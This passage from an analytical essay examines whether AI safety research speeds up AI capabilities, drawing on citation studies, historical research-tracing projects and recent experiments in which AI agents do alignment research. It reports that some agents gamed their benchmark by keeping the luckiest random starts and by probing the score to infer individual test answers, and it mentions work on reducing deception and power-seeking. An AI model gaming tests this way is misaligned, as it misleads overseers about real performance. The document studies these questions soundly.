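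Toner and Acharya included 4,039 papers on reward learning, the area closest to RLHF, but called it a more awkward fit for AI safety than the other two areas because much of the work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Their report also gives conflicting estimates of how much of one group of papers was relevant, 81% in one table and 56% in another. Counting all the reward learning papers as safety research would make spillover look rarer than it is.

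ETO found that AI safety papers averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. But these citations may come from other safety researchers, and a few papers account for most of them. In ETO's newer data, 14% of the safety articles with American authors were among the world's most cited tenth, and that 14% received about 68% of the citations to American safety research.

### How interpretability research influences other work

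The closest thing to a measurement of influence is a study of natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with getting computers to handle human language. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examined how work on interpretability and analysis affects the rest of NLP. It started with papers from the field's two main conferences between 2018 and 2023, then added the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, producing a network of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

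The Citation Success Index compares subfields by the probability that a random paper from one has more citations than a random paper from another published in the same year. In 2023, an interpretability paper was 57.1% likely to have more citations than a machine translation paper. A few famous papers can't determine the index. Suppose three interpretability papers have 1,000, 1 and 1 citations, and three translation papers have 5 each. The interpretability papers average 334 citations, but they have more citations in only three of the nine possible pairings, so their index is 33%. The index is therefore useful for judging how a typical paper fares, but it would not reveal an influence as concentrated as that of RLHF.

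Mosbach and colleagues also measured betweenness centrality, which is high for papers that connect other papers. For a paper v, it is the sum, over all pairs of other papers s and t, of

σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t).

Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes from s to t along citations, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. Researchers usually divide the sum by the number of pairs. The median for interpretability papers was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, the highest after papers on large language models, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. On the usual scale, a typical interpretability paper lies on the shortest routes between about one pair of papers in eight million, which is a lot in such a large network.

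However, a central paper may not have changed anybody's work. If a survey article is the only link between five papers on model design and five on interpretability, it lies on the shortest path for all 25 pairs with one paper from each group. It would get a high centrality score even if no model designer had ever used an interpretability finding.

Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. This was also true among conference papers whose subfield was already known, where 63% of the 2,283 citations came from other subfields. Classification errors could have inflated the outside share among papers from other venues, because the classifier that labelled them found only 42% of the interpretability papers in a hand-checked set, and any it missed would have been counted as outside work. In papers on large language models, 11.2% of references were to interpretability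 papers, which made up only about 5% of the papers at the two conferences.

To find out how interpretability research had influenced other work, Mosbach and colleagues examined the titles and abstracts of 556 papers. These included 456 from other subfields that the search engine Semantic Scholar had automatically rated as strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. About a third of the 456 proposed new methods, including ways to improve in-context learning and to reduce bias. This is good evidence that interpretability leads to new methods, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers started from ten unusually successful papers. Some of the methods, such as those for reducing bias, also would not count as capability gains.

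Interpretability research had less influence on the most prominent papers. Of the 50 most cited papers from other subfields, most of which introduced popular datasets, models or methods, 28 showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that interpretability findings probably did not drive this work. The other 22 papers did show a strong influence, but automatic ratings of citations cannot establish that a finding changed a design.

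They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not that it would have been impossible. This is rare direct evidence on whether the research sped up progress, though they did not ask respondents by how much. People who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than people who didn't, perhaps because they knew more of its ordinary papers. Of the five areas in the survey, respondents thought interpretability mattered least to engineering large language models, and 31% said it was not important there. Few respondents were in a position to know what happens inside commercial products, since 41% were doctoral students and only about a fifth were researchers in industry.

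These results apply only partly to safety research. Mosbach and colleagues included any paper that aimed to understand language systems more deeply, and most of these papers had no safety motive. Their starting set also left out articles on LessWrong and on Anthropic's website, where some of the most clearly safety-motivated interpretability work appeared.

### Patents and code

Patents and software can give more direct evidence of use than citations between papers. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, looked for responsible AI papers, on topics such as fairness, privacy and explainability, in US patents and in public code on GitHub. They compared 174,705 abstracts with 25 keywords and kept the closest 1%, or 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022. (The size of this set reflects the cut-off they chose, so it is not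 an estimate of the size of the field.)

Only a small share of the papers reached patents or code, and those tended to be highly cited. Papers took about a year to reach code and up to eight years to reach a patent, so a patent search today could miss much of the eventual influence of recent papers. A patent that cites a fairness paper may also be for a bias-detection tool, which uses the research but is not a capability spillover.

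### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

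The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few authors having many collaborators, not from anything specific to safety and ethics.

The data contain no capability papers, so they cannot show whether ideas pass from safety research to capabilities research. Adding capability papers would reveal shared authors but still miss people who use an idea without working with its originators. Fu and colleagues, for example, designed H3 after reading about induction heads and did not need to co-author a paper with anyone at Anthropic. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because citations are a noisy sign of how people receive an idea, but they acknowledge that co-authorship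 misses this passive influence.

Co-authorship is more informative about ideas that researchers carry between institutions. *What holds AI safety together*, a study by social science doctoral students, maps the 1,815 researchers who wrote 200 well-known safety papers. Fewer than 10% of them had several affiliations, but this group made up over 60% of the quarter of researchers with the highest betweenness centrality. Most of the group had moved mid-career, often between universities and companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more of the papers than any other institution but were much less central, which suggests that their researchers wrote mainly with colleagues.

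Safety researchers at these companies could pass ideas to capabilities teams in meetings or by changing jobs, and a network of safety papers would not show this. One reader asked for a similar map of capabilities research, and the students replied that they were considering it as a comparison.

### What the published record misses

The companies where spillover is most likely also publish the most heavily cited research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578, but the companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had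 more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities.

Much of what these companies know never reaches the public. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, just as techniques such as RLHF became commercially valuable. The decline appeared steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back research for competitive reasons. Safety organizations also withhold work. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) noted in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its research, for security reasons.

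Databases can miss even famous published papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. They counted 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's research, so including this paper would have raised the total by about 73%.

The counts also depend on which company papers are classed as safety research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Strauss and colleagues found 383 using a broader definition, a longer period and more companies. Ren and colleagues argue that people often treat work as safety research just because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. They write that some of it would pass for ordinary capabilities research if it had different authors and a new framing.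 Counting such papers as safety research would raise the measured rate of spillover, because improving capabilities was close to their purpose.

Citation counts can overstate or understate a paper's influence. Authors cite papers to be polite, to satisfy reviewers or to fill in the background, and Mosbach and colleagues found that influential interpretability papers received more citations as background than for their methods. Authors also often stop citing a technique once it is well known. They may write "RLHF" and cite a recent model or nothing. Mosbach and colleagues point to earlier work which found that most of the papers NLP researchers cite are less than five years old, whereas the 2017 paper on human preferences is now nine years old.

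Missed uses and background citations do not cancel each other out. Suppose that 100 teams use a safety technique to improve their models. Fifty never publish, and 20 of the rest do not cite the original paper, which leaves 30 that cite it. Another 300 papers cite it only as background. Counting every citation as a use would give 330 uses instead of 100, while missing 70 of the real ones.

### Citations from capability papers

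Nobody appears to have published a count of how often capability papers cite safety papers. The 2026 classification labels both kinds of paper at three conferences and lists the study of citation networks as possible future work. Such a count would be a useful first step, but it would have to correct for the biases above before anyone could read it as a rate of spillover.

The data on interpretability are the best available guide. Among the survey respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said that it gave them research ideas, so modest influence is probably common, at least where researchers publish openly. This is some evidence that capabilities researchers do not ignore such work. It is much weaker evidence of large spillovers, since more than half of the most cited papers from other subfields showed no strong influence from interpretability.

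## How a study could measure the rate of spillover

Nobody appears to have measured how often safety research advances capabilities, but people in other fields have traced inventions back to the research behind them since the 1960s. Their results depended heavily on which inventions they started from and how far back they looked.

### Weapons and other inventions

In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending had paid off. For its Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a cargo aircraft. Each team compared a system with the older one it replaced and listed the new science and technology. The team then asked the engineers who had used each new idea where they got it, asked the people they named the same question, and continued until it reached the originator.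 The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), states that the teams traced 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it.

In *Project Hindsight*, their 1967 summary in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson reported that nearly 95% of these events answered a recognized defence need. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science, meaning research not aimed at a practical problem, though they added that such research might still be valuable over 50 years or more. They also reported that weapons improved mainly because many innovations worked together, and that only 10% of these innovations had existed when engineers designed the older system.

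The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). TRACES examined the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (a material used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way of trapping molecules for study). It went as far back as the 1850s and classed about 70% of the events as non-mission research, done for the sake of knowledge.

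The time window explains part of this contradiction. Hindsight's teams ignored everything before 1945, which left only nine years for BULLPUP, a missile that went into development in 1954. In the TRACES data, 70% of non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of mission-oriented events, which aimed at a particular application. If 70 of 100 events were non-mission and, for simplicity, the other 30 were all mission-oriented, a researcher who looked back only 20 years would find 21 non-mission events and about 19 mission-oriented ones. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to 53%, or to 48% with a ten-year limit.

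That is still far from 0.3%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of starting points. Hindsight's teams started from improved versions of existing weapons and counted only what the older version lacked, so they left out any science that both versions used. TRACES started from things that had not existed before. People studying AI would face the same choice. They would miss RLHF if they compared a 2026 chatbot with a 2024 one, because both used it, but it would be near the top of their list if they compared ChatGPT with the original GPT-3.

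The two groups also defined their categories differently, and each reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor.

### Medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps doubted that lessons from weapons research applied to medicine. In 1976 they published a study of ten advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. Forty physicians suggested advances, and another 40 to 50 specialists voted on them. Comroe and Dripps then worked with 144 consultants to list 137 bodies of knowledge that the advances had required. They examined about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as essential. They classed 62% of these as basic research, which they defined as research into the mechanism behind an effect, even if the researchers were interested in a disease. Of the 529 articles, 41% came from researchers who had shown no clinical interest at the time.

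*From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) tried to repeat this study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that it was impossible. Hundreds of doctors, nurses and managers voted on the main advances, but the researchers could not find a rule for deciding where an essential body of knowledge ended. For example, doctors began routinely giving steroids before premature births only after someone had combined the results of earlier trials, so the statistical method for combining trials was arguably essential too.

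The researchers switched to a more mechanical method. They collected recent papers on five of the advances, gathered everything these papers cited, kept the most cited 5%, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. This time, only between 2% and 21% of the research counted as basic. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into these figures. They had also changed the medical field and the way they classified papers. But if such changes can turn 62% into 21% or less, we can't learn much about medicine in general from either figure.

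### A design for AI safety research

This study design is an original proposal, not a published protocol. Researchers would take a random sample of safety papers and check how often developers used them. They would also take a list of major capability advances and check how many came from safety research.

Tracing backwards from successes cannot show what share of research leads to anything. Hindsight had this limitation, as did the later studies of a tank, a helicopter and two missiles that *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) drew on. In medicine, a companion project to Grant and colleagues' study traced forwards from 20-year-old research.

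The forward trace would cover safety work from 2017 to 2020, including preprints, workshop papers, forum posts and company web pages. A work would qualify if text written at the time, such as its introduction, a grant application or an announcement, stated a safety purpose. Coders would see only this text and would record whether safety was the only stated purpose or one of several, as in the 2017 paper on human preferences, so readers could see the rate under both definitions.

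Checking every paper would take too long, so the coders would draw at random from a broad list of works on safety topics until they had found 300 that were safety-motivated. If they had to draw 1,000 works from a list of 10,000, they could estimate that the whole list contains about 3,000 safety-motivated works. They would then follow each of the 300 for six years, so that developers had the same amount of time to use each one.

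For the backward trace, a panel with no stake in the dispute would list perhaps 30 major capability advances before anyone looked into their origins. The list should include successful products as well as new designs and training methods. For each advance, the researchers would name the older system used for comparison and report what they found looking back five, ten and 20 years. They would also trace the people and teams involved, to avoid missing cases like GPT-3.

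Both traces rely partly on citations, which the coders would sort by function:

| Function | What the citing work does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Mentions the safety work while introducing a subject | A history of chatbots cites the 2017 paper on human preferences |
| Comparison | Tests its own method against the safety work's | A paper on a new training method reports results for RLHF too |
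| Use | Takes over a method, finding, dataset or piece of code | H3's designers build their tests around an account of induction heads |

Only the third kind is evidence of adoption, and only if the citing work made a model more capable or more useful. Coders would classify each citation by reading the sentences around it, or classify a random 200 if there were thousands. A language model could do the first sorting, but people would have to check samples of both the citations it accepted and those it rejected. The coders would also search for the names of techniques, since authors often stop citing a technique once it is well known.

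A citation in a research paper does not show that anyone used the idea in a deployed model. The researchers would therefore look for confirmation in developers' technical reports and public code, and would interview engineers and ask them, as Hindsight did, where they got the idea. They would count a use as documented if a report or code showed it, and as probable if two people who worked on the model described it independently. They would publish the rate with and without the probable cases.

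To find out whether safety-motivated work differs from other AI research, the researchers would match each of the 300 works with one that has no stated safety purpose but is from the same year, on the same subject and from a similar institution. They should not match on citations, because useful papers are cited more, and matching on citations would hide part of the difference. Suppose that developers adopted 4% of the safety works and 10% of the matched ones. The difference would be six percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly two to ten, so developers would clearly be less likely to adopt safety work. If they had adopted 6% of the matched works, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 5.5 points, and 300 pairs would be too few to tell whether the rates differed.

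Finally, experts would estimate the counterfactual delay for each adopted technique, which is how long others would have taken to develop the same thing. They would read a description of the field just before the work appeared and give a low, middle and high estimate. The researchers would leave authors and motives out of the descriptions and mix safety techniques with matched ones. Any expert would recognize RLHF, but the researchers could still avoid mentioning that the study was about safety. They could also include some techniques that two groups had discovered independently. They should then give less weight to an expert who guessed two years for a technique that a second group finished within two months.

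The experts should give one answer for a world without the paper's authors and another for a world without any safety-motivated researchers. They should also estimate how much AI development as a whole would have slowed.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers adopted 12 of the 300 works. The rate is 4%, but another random sample would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, is

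(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.04 and n = 300, the interval is (0.0464 ± 0.0231)/1.0128, or about 2.3% to 6.9%. If there are 3,000 safety-motivated works, developers adopted between about 70 and 200 of them.

The simplest textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.8% to 6.2%, but it works badly for rare events. If the researchers had found no adoptions, it would give a range from zero to zero, as if they had proved that adoption never happens. The Wilson interval would run from zero to 1.3%.

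So far this is only a rate of adoption. Spillover includes only the adoptions that saved time, so if four of the 12 saved none, the rate of spillover would be eight in 300, or 2.7%.

Suppose instead that all 12 works saved time, with 11 bringing AI development forward by six hours each and the twelfth by 40 days. If the savings can be added together, they total 42.75 days, and the twelfth work accounts for 94% of that.

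Multiplying the sample's total by ten gives the right total for all 3,000 works on average, but one large case can make every individual estimate far too high or far too low. Suppose the 3,000 works contain 110 of the small cases and only this one large case, so that the true total is 27.5 + 40 = 67.5 days. A random sample of 300 has a 10% chance of including the large case. Multiplying by ten gives about 428 days if the sample includes it and about 28 days if it doesn't.

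The researchers can fix this if they find the large case in the backward trace. They would remove it from the random sample, count it once, and multiply only the remaining cases by ten. They would get about 67.5 days whether or not the sample had included the large case. They should still publish the frequency and size of spillovers separately, with a range of estimates for each large case. Christiano and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT ran from one to 16 weeks, so uncertainty about one large case could easily exceed the combined effect of all the small ones.

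A plain count can undervalue important advances. Hindsight's teams gave every event the same weight, so the transistor, one of the few events they credited to basic science, counted no more than a minor improvement to a single weapon. Hindsight's final report acknowledges that equal weights are reasonable only within one system, since an advance that improves many systems must be worth more.

### Objections

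Anyone who lists major advances will think of famous ones, and people already know which of those came from safety research. So the frequency should come only from the random sample, and the panel should fix its list in advance and keep the advances that turn out to be unconnected to safety. The researchers should also follow up failures, because a safety method might fail at its original purpose and still help somebody build a better model. Hindsight did not investigate failed research, but its teams kept finding useful technology that engineers had developed for NAVAHO, a missile that never entered service.

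People may also misremember why they did something, especially after it has become famous or controversial. Using only text written at the time avoids this, but that text may be insincere. Researchers may mention safety because a funder likes it, or leave it out because conference reviewers don't. The study can measure only stated purposes, though it could check whether the rate differs for works funded by a safety organization.

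Secrecy is a harder problem. Hindsight's planners expected laboratories to guard commercial secrets from outside contractors, so they used the government's own staff. For AI, a government institute could collect confidential answers from company employees and publish only the totals. Even then, some companies would cooperate more than others. One Hindsight team found that firms gladly supplied reports of their contributions, while government laboratories often lacked the records, time or motivation to do so.

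The researchers could estimate how many adoptions they had missed by comparing two sources. Suppose they found nine of the 12 adoptions in documents and eight through interviews, with five appearing in both. Through interviews, they found five of the nine documented adoptions, or 56%. If they also found 56% of all adoptions that way, the true number is 8/0.56, or about 14, and the rate is nearly 5%.

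This correction is probably too small, because both sources tend to include the same easy-to-find cases. When two Hindsight teams separately studied the same torpedo, one investigated almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other's. If the smaller list had 100 events, the larger would have 140, with 90 on both, and the same calculation would give a total of about 156. But Hindsight's final report estimates that the larger list contained less than 70% of the possible events, which implies a total of more than 200. Company secrets could be even harder to find, since a company that keeps a technique out of its reports may also forbid its engineers to discuss it.

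Coders will disagree too. Comroe and Dripps asked reviewers to repeat part of their selection. The reviewers chose an average of 8.4 key articles from each list, compared with Comroe and Dripps's 6.7, and it is unclear how often they chose the same ones. In the AI study, two coders should judge every work separately. Suppose both mark the same nine of 300 works as adopted, one also marks four others, and the second marks five different ones. They agree on 291 works, or 97%, but mainly because most works are obviously not adopted. They agree on only half of the 18 that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rate would be 3% if both coders must mark a work for it to count, and 6% if one is enough.

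However, researchers can disagree about individual cases and still reach similar overall results. The two torpedo teams studied different sets of events but found much the same pattern of funding sources, costs and types of organization.

### Which results would favour each view

The backward trace is the main test of Habryka's view that safety research has had a large effect. His view would gain support if several of the biggest advances came from safety-motivated work and experts thought AI development would have been months slower without that work. If the experts consistently estimated delays of only a few days, even for RLHF and GPT-3, that would be strong evidence against his view.

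Christiano's view predicts short delays and few major advances that depended on safety researchers. Christiano also argued that safety researchers contribute less to capabilities because they aren't trying to, which predicts that developers adopted less of their work than of the matched papers. If developers adopted just as much of it, that argument would look weak, although safety researchers might still have had little total effect because there were so few of them.

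The researchers would need another measurement to test the companies' claim that safety and capabilities are one kind of progress. The coders would pick out the methods that other groups had shown to improve safety, and the researchers would test the same model with and without each one. They would leave out the many safety papers that fail to make anything safer, because a method that improves neither safety nor capabilities can't show whether the two are separable. If 50 of 60 methods also raised general capabilities, the companies' claim would look mostly true. If only ten did, safety researchers would have plenty of ways to make models safer without making them more capable.

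## What the record implies for automated alignment research

Nobody has run such a study, so a company deciding how much alignment research to hand over to AI agents has to weigh spillover with rough estimates. One of the clearest came out of an argument in 2023. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture argued that nobody should speed up AI for the sake of safety without overwhelming evidence that this would help. A commenter replied that the argument needed numbers, and suggested three:

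- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter put it at 1–10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%.
- C is the harm from speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. The commenter guessed 10.

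In a month, safety researchers make a month of safety progress and bring capabilities forward by A × B months. Bringing capabilities forward by a month does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the harm is A × B × C times the benefit. With these numbers, the harm is 1–10% of the benefit.

The commenter thought the true figure was nearer 1%, because research accounts for less than 30% of what speeds up AI. The rest comes from factors such as computing power and experience with products. Avoiding spillover can also slow a field's progress. A field that gave up 30% of its topics would lose much more than 30% of its progress, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics. The commenter concluded that spillover was worth thinking about but was not a major consideration in choosing safety projects.

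The commenter believed most of the disagreement was about B. Many people in AI safety seemed to put B at about 100%, or at 1,000% for good alignment work. If A is 10% and C is 10, the harm equals the benefit when B is 100% and is ten times the benefit when B is 1,000%. B is also an average, so a few large spillovers could account for most of it.

### What changes when agents do the research

AI agents could make A much larger because they are cheap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid human researchers $150 an hour, while each of their agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage. Suppose that agents do as much alignment research as today's AI researchers do research of every kind. A is then 1, and if B and C stay the same, A × B × C is 100%, so the harm cancels the benefit. Other values of B and C give very different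 results:

| With A = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| B = 10% | 30% | 100% | 300% |
| B = 100% | 300% | 1,000% | 3,000% |

These figures are too pessimistic. Raising A from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the spillover by ten, but the formula keeps safety progress at one month per month despite the larger workforce. If safety progress and spillover both grew in proportion to research effort, both would be ten times as large, and the harm would still be 10% of the benefit.

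In practice, safety and capabilities research probably both have diminishing returns. Suppose that progress in each grows with the square root of effort. With A at 10%, spillover adds 1% to the effort on capabilities, which then advance 0.5% faster, and the harm is 5% of the benefit. With A at 100%, spillover adds 10% to the effort, and capabilities advance 4.9% faster. Multiplying by C gives a harm of 0.49 months of safety progress at the old rate. But safety research now advances about 3.2 (√10) times as fast, so the harm is about 15% of the benefit. It would approach 100% only if the extra alignment research added almost nothing to safety while its spillover kept growing in proportion to the research.

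C could also change. The commenter thought it had been much less than 10 in the past, when a faster timetable would have cut short little other useful preparation, and would rise as more of society prepared for AI. But safety research may be worth more when researchers can study dangerous systems directly, which would lower C.

Conjecture also worried that small gains in capabilities compound. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a critic answered that if capabilities grow exponentially, a discovery brings later milestones forward only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. For example, a discovery that moves the field to where it would have been in two weeks brings later milestones forward by two weeks. This is also true if growth is faster than exponential, as long as the speed of progress depends only on how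 advanced AI already is.

If tools from automated alignment research made all AI research 5% faster from now on, a milestone two years away would arrive about five weeks early. So the software for running automated researchers might matter more than anything the agents discover with it.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Two studies from Anthropic show what automated alignment research looks like so far. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model on a weak model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

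The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers instead. If w is 60%, s is 75% and c is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

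The comparison makes the agents look better than they were, because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked to be scored on the test questions. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Some worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose.

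The methods also worked less well on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 at checking maths answers but only 0.47 at checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on maths and reduced performance on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's opinions, and corrects the labels accordingly. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical write-up gives it a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. The test was therefore weak, and the researchers suspected they had not drawn out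 Sonnet 4's opinions well.

If such a method worked at full scale, it would probably have large spillovers. A company that already has correct answers can train on them without a weak teacher, so the method would be most valuable on tasks that nobody can label reliably, such as judging long pieces of writing or research plans. Safety researchers want to supervise AI on those tasks, and developers want to train better models on them, as they did with earlier oversight research. The method failed with Sonnet 4, so there is no evidence yet of either benefit in a commercial model.

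The newsletter Import AI (2026) concluded more broadly from the study that AI will learn to improve its own performance on more and more tasks. Nothing in the agents' set-up is specific to alignment. They need a problem, a score and somewhere to run experiments. The team published its code, so anyone could give similar agents a capabilities benchmark instead.

### Reducing ten alignment failures

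In August, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write a short paper about it and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and another AI system checked their code for rule-breaking.

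Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured what share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another, the ordinary average is 26%, but the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.02), or 10%. An agent therefore gains little from improving on only one benchmark.

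For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing usually still worked when an automated auditor questioned the model in scenarios the auditor had invented. They also worked on larger models, which were 4.5 times the original size for deception and between 1.8 and 4.7 times for the other behaviours.

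Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people by collecting 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years in the field and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's capabilities and improved its safety score.

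This comparison was also uneven, as the researchers acknowledged. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. More surprisingly, the agents performed about equally well in 30 runs that began with a human idea and 30 that didn't.

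A method failed the capability check if it clearly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, primary-school maths or following instructions. An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten methods, and maths scores for seven. But instruction-following got worse with all ten, falling by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them.

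Those five drops passed because the tests were small. With 200 questions and a score near 70%, the 95% interval extends more than six points in each direction, so the intervals before and after training stop overlapping only when the score falls by nearly 13 points. No single drop was conclusive, but ten out of ten is hard to put down to chance. If the methods had no effect, it would be as likely as ten heads in a row, or one in 1,024. (The evidence is a little weaker than that because the ten runs shared five starting models.)

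So these methods had an alignment tax, as early RLHF did, and there is little sign that they directly improved capabilities. However, the check would not have stopped a method that did, because it only rejected methods that made a model much less capable.

The agents also produced few new techniques that others could use. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach based on earlier work. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the novel method for power-seeking did much better in the audit than the usual one, but the novel method for flattery did worse.

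In the experiment closest to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best set contained only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already been through some alignment training, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

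If it did, a company could save time and money on alignment training and might release models sooner. Habryka worried about this commercial route with RLHF, and no test of knowledge, maths or instruction-following would detect it.

### Whether agents spill over more than people

B may be higher for agents, partly because they do best on problems with clear scores, which are more common in capabilities research than in alignment research. If companies give agents the alignment problems that agents are good at, they will tend to pick the ones most like capabilities research. Anthropic said that it chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because the problem has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are not so neat.

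The same agents can also do both alignment and capabilities research. A person who has spent ten years on alignment theory may be of little use to a team that trains large models, but a company can reassign an agent by changing its instructions. What the company learns about running agents on alignment problems will help it run them on capabilities problems too. For example, Wen and colleagues got better results when they let agents plan their own work.

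But companies would probably have learned this anyway. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. A company that already relies on agents this much doesn't need alignment researchers to show it how to use them. The software from the two studies might help smaller groups more, if they don't have agent systems of their own.

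Agents also give a company more control over spillover. Human researchers choose topics partly out of curiosity and to advance their careers, and many leave if they cannot publish, whereas agents work on whatever the company assigns. The company can choose problems with few commercial uses, test every result for effects on capabilities, and keep the riskiest results from its other teams. But it may not do so, because it profits from the spillover.

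The effect on capabilities also depends on whether alignment research adds to a company's total effort or takes resources from capabilities. Suppose a company moves 20% of its capabilities agents and chips to alignment, and B is 10%. Capabilities work keeps 80% of its original effort and gains 2% from spillover, so it slows down to 82%. If the company instead buys enough extra chips to do the same alignment work, the effort on capabilities rises by 2%. The extra chips could do more harm later, because the company can reassign them to capabilities.

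### Errors that nobody catches

Automated alignment research might also do less good than it appears to. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that it could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

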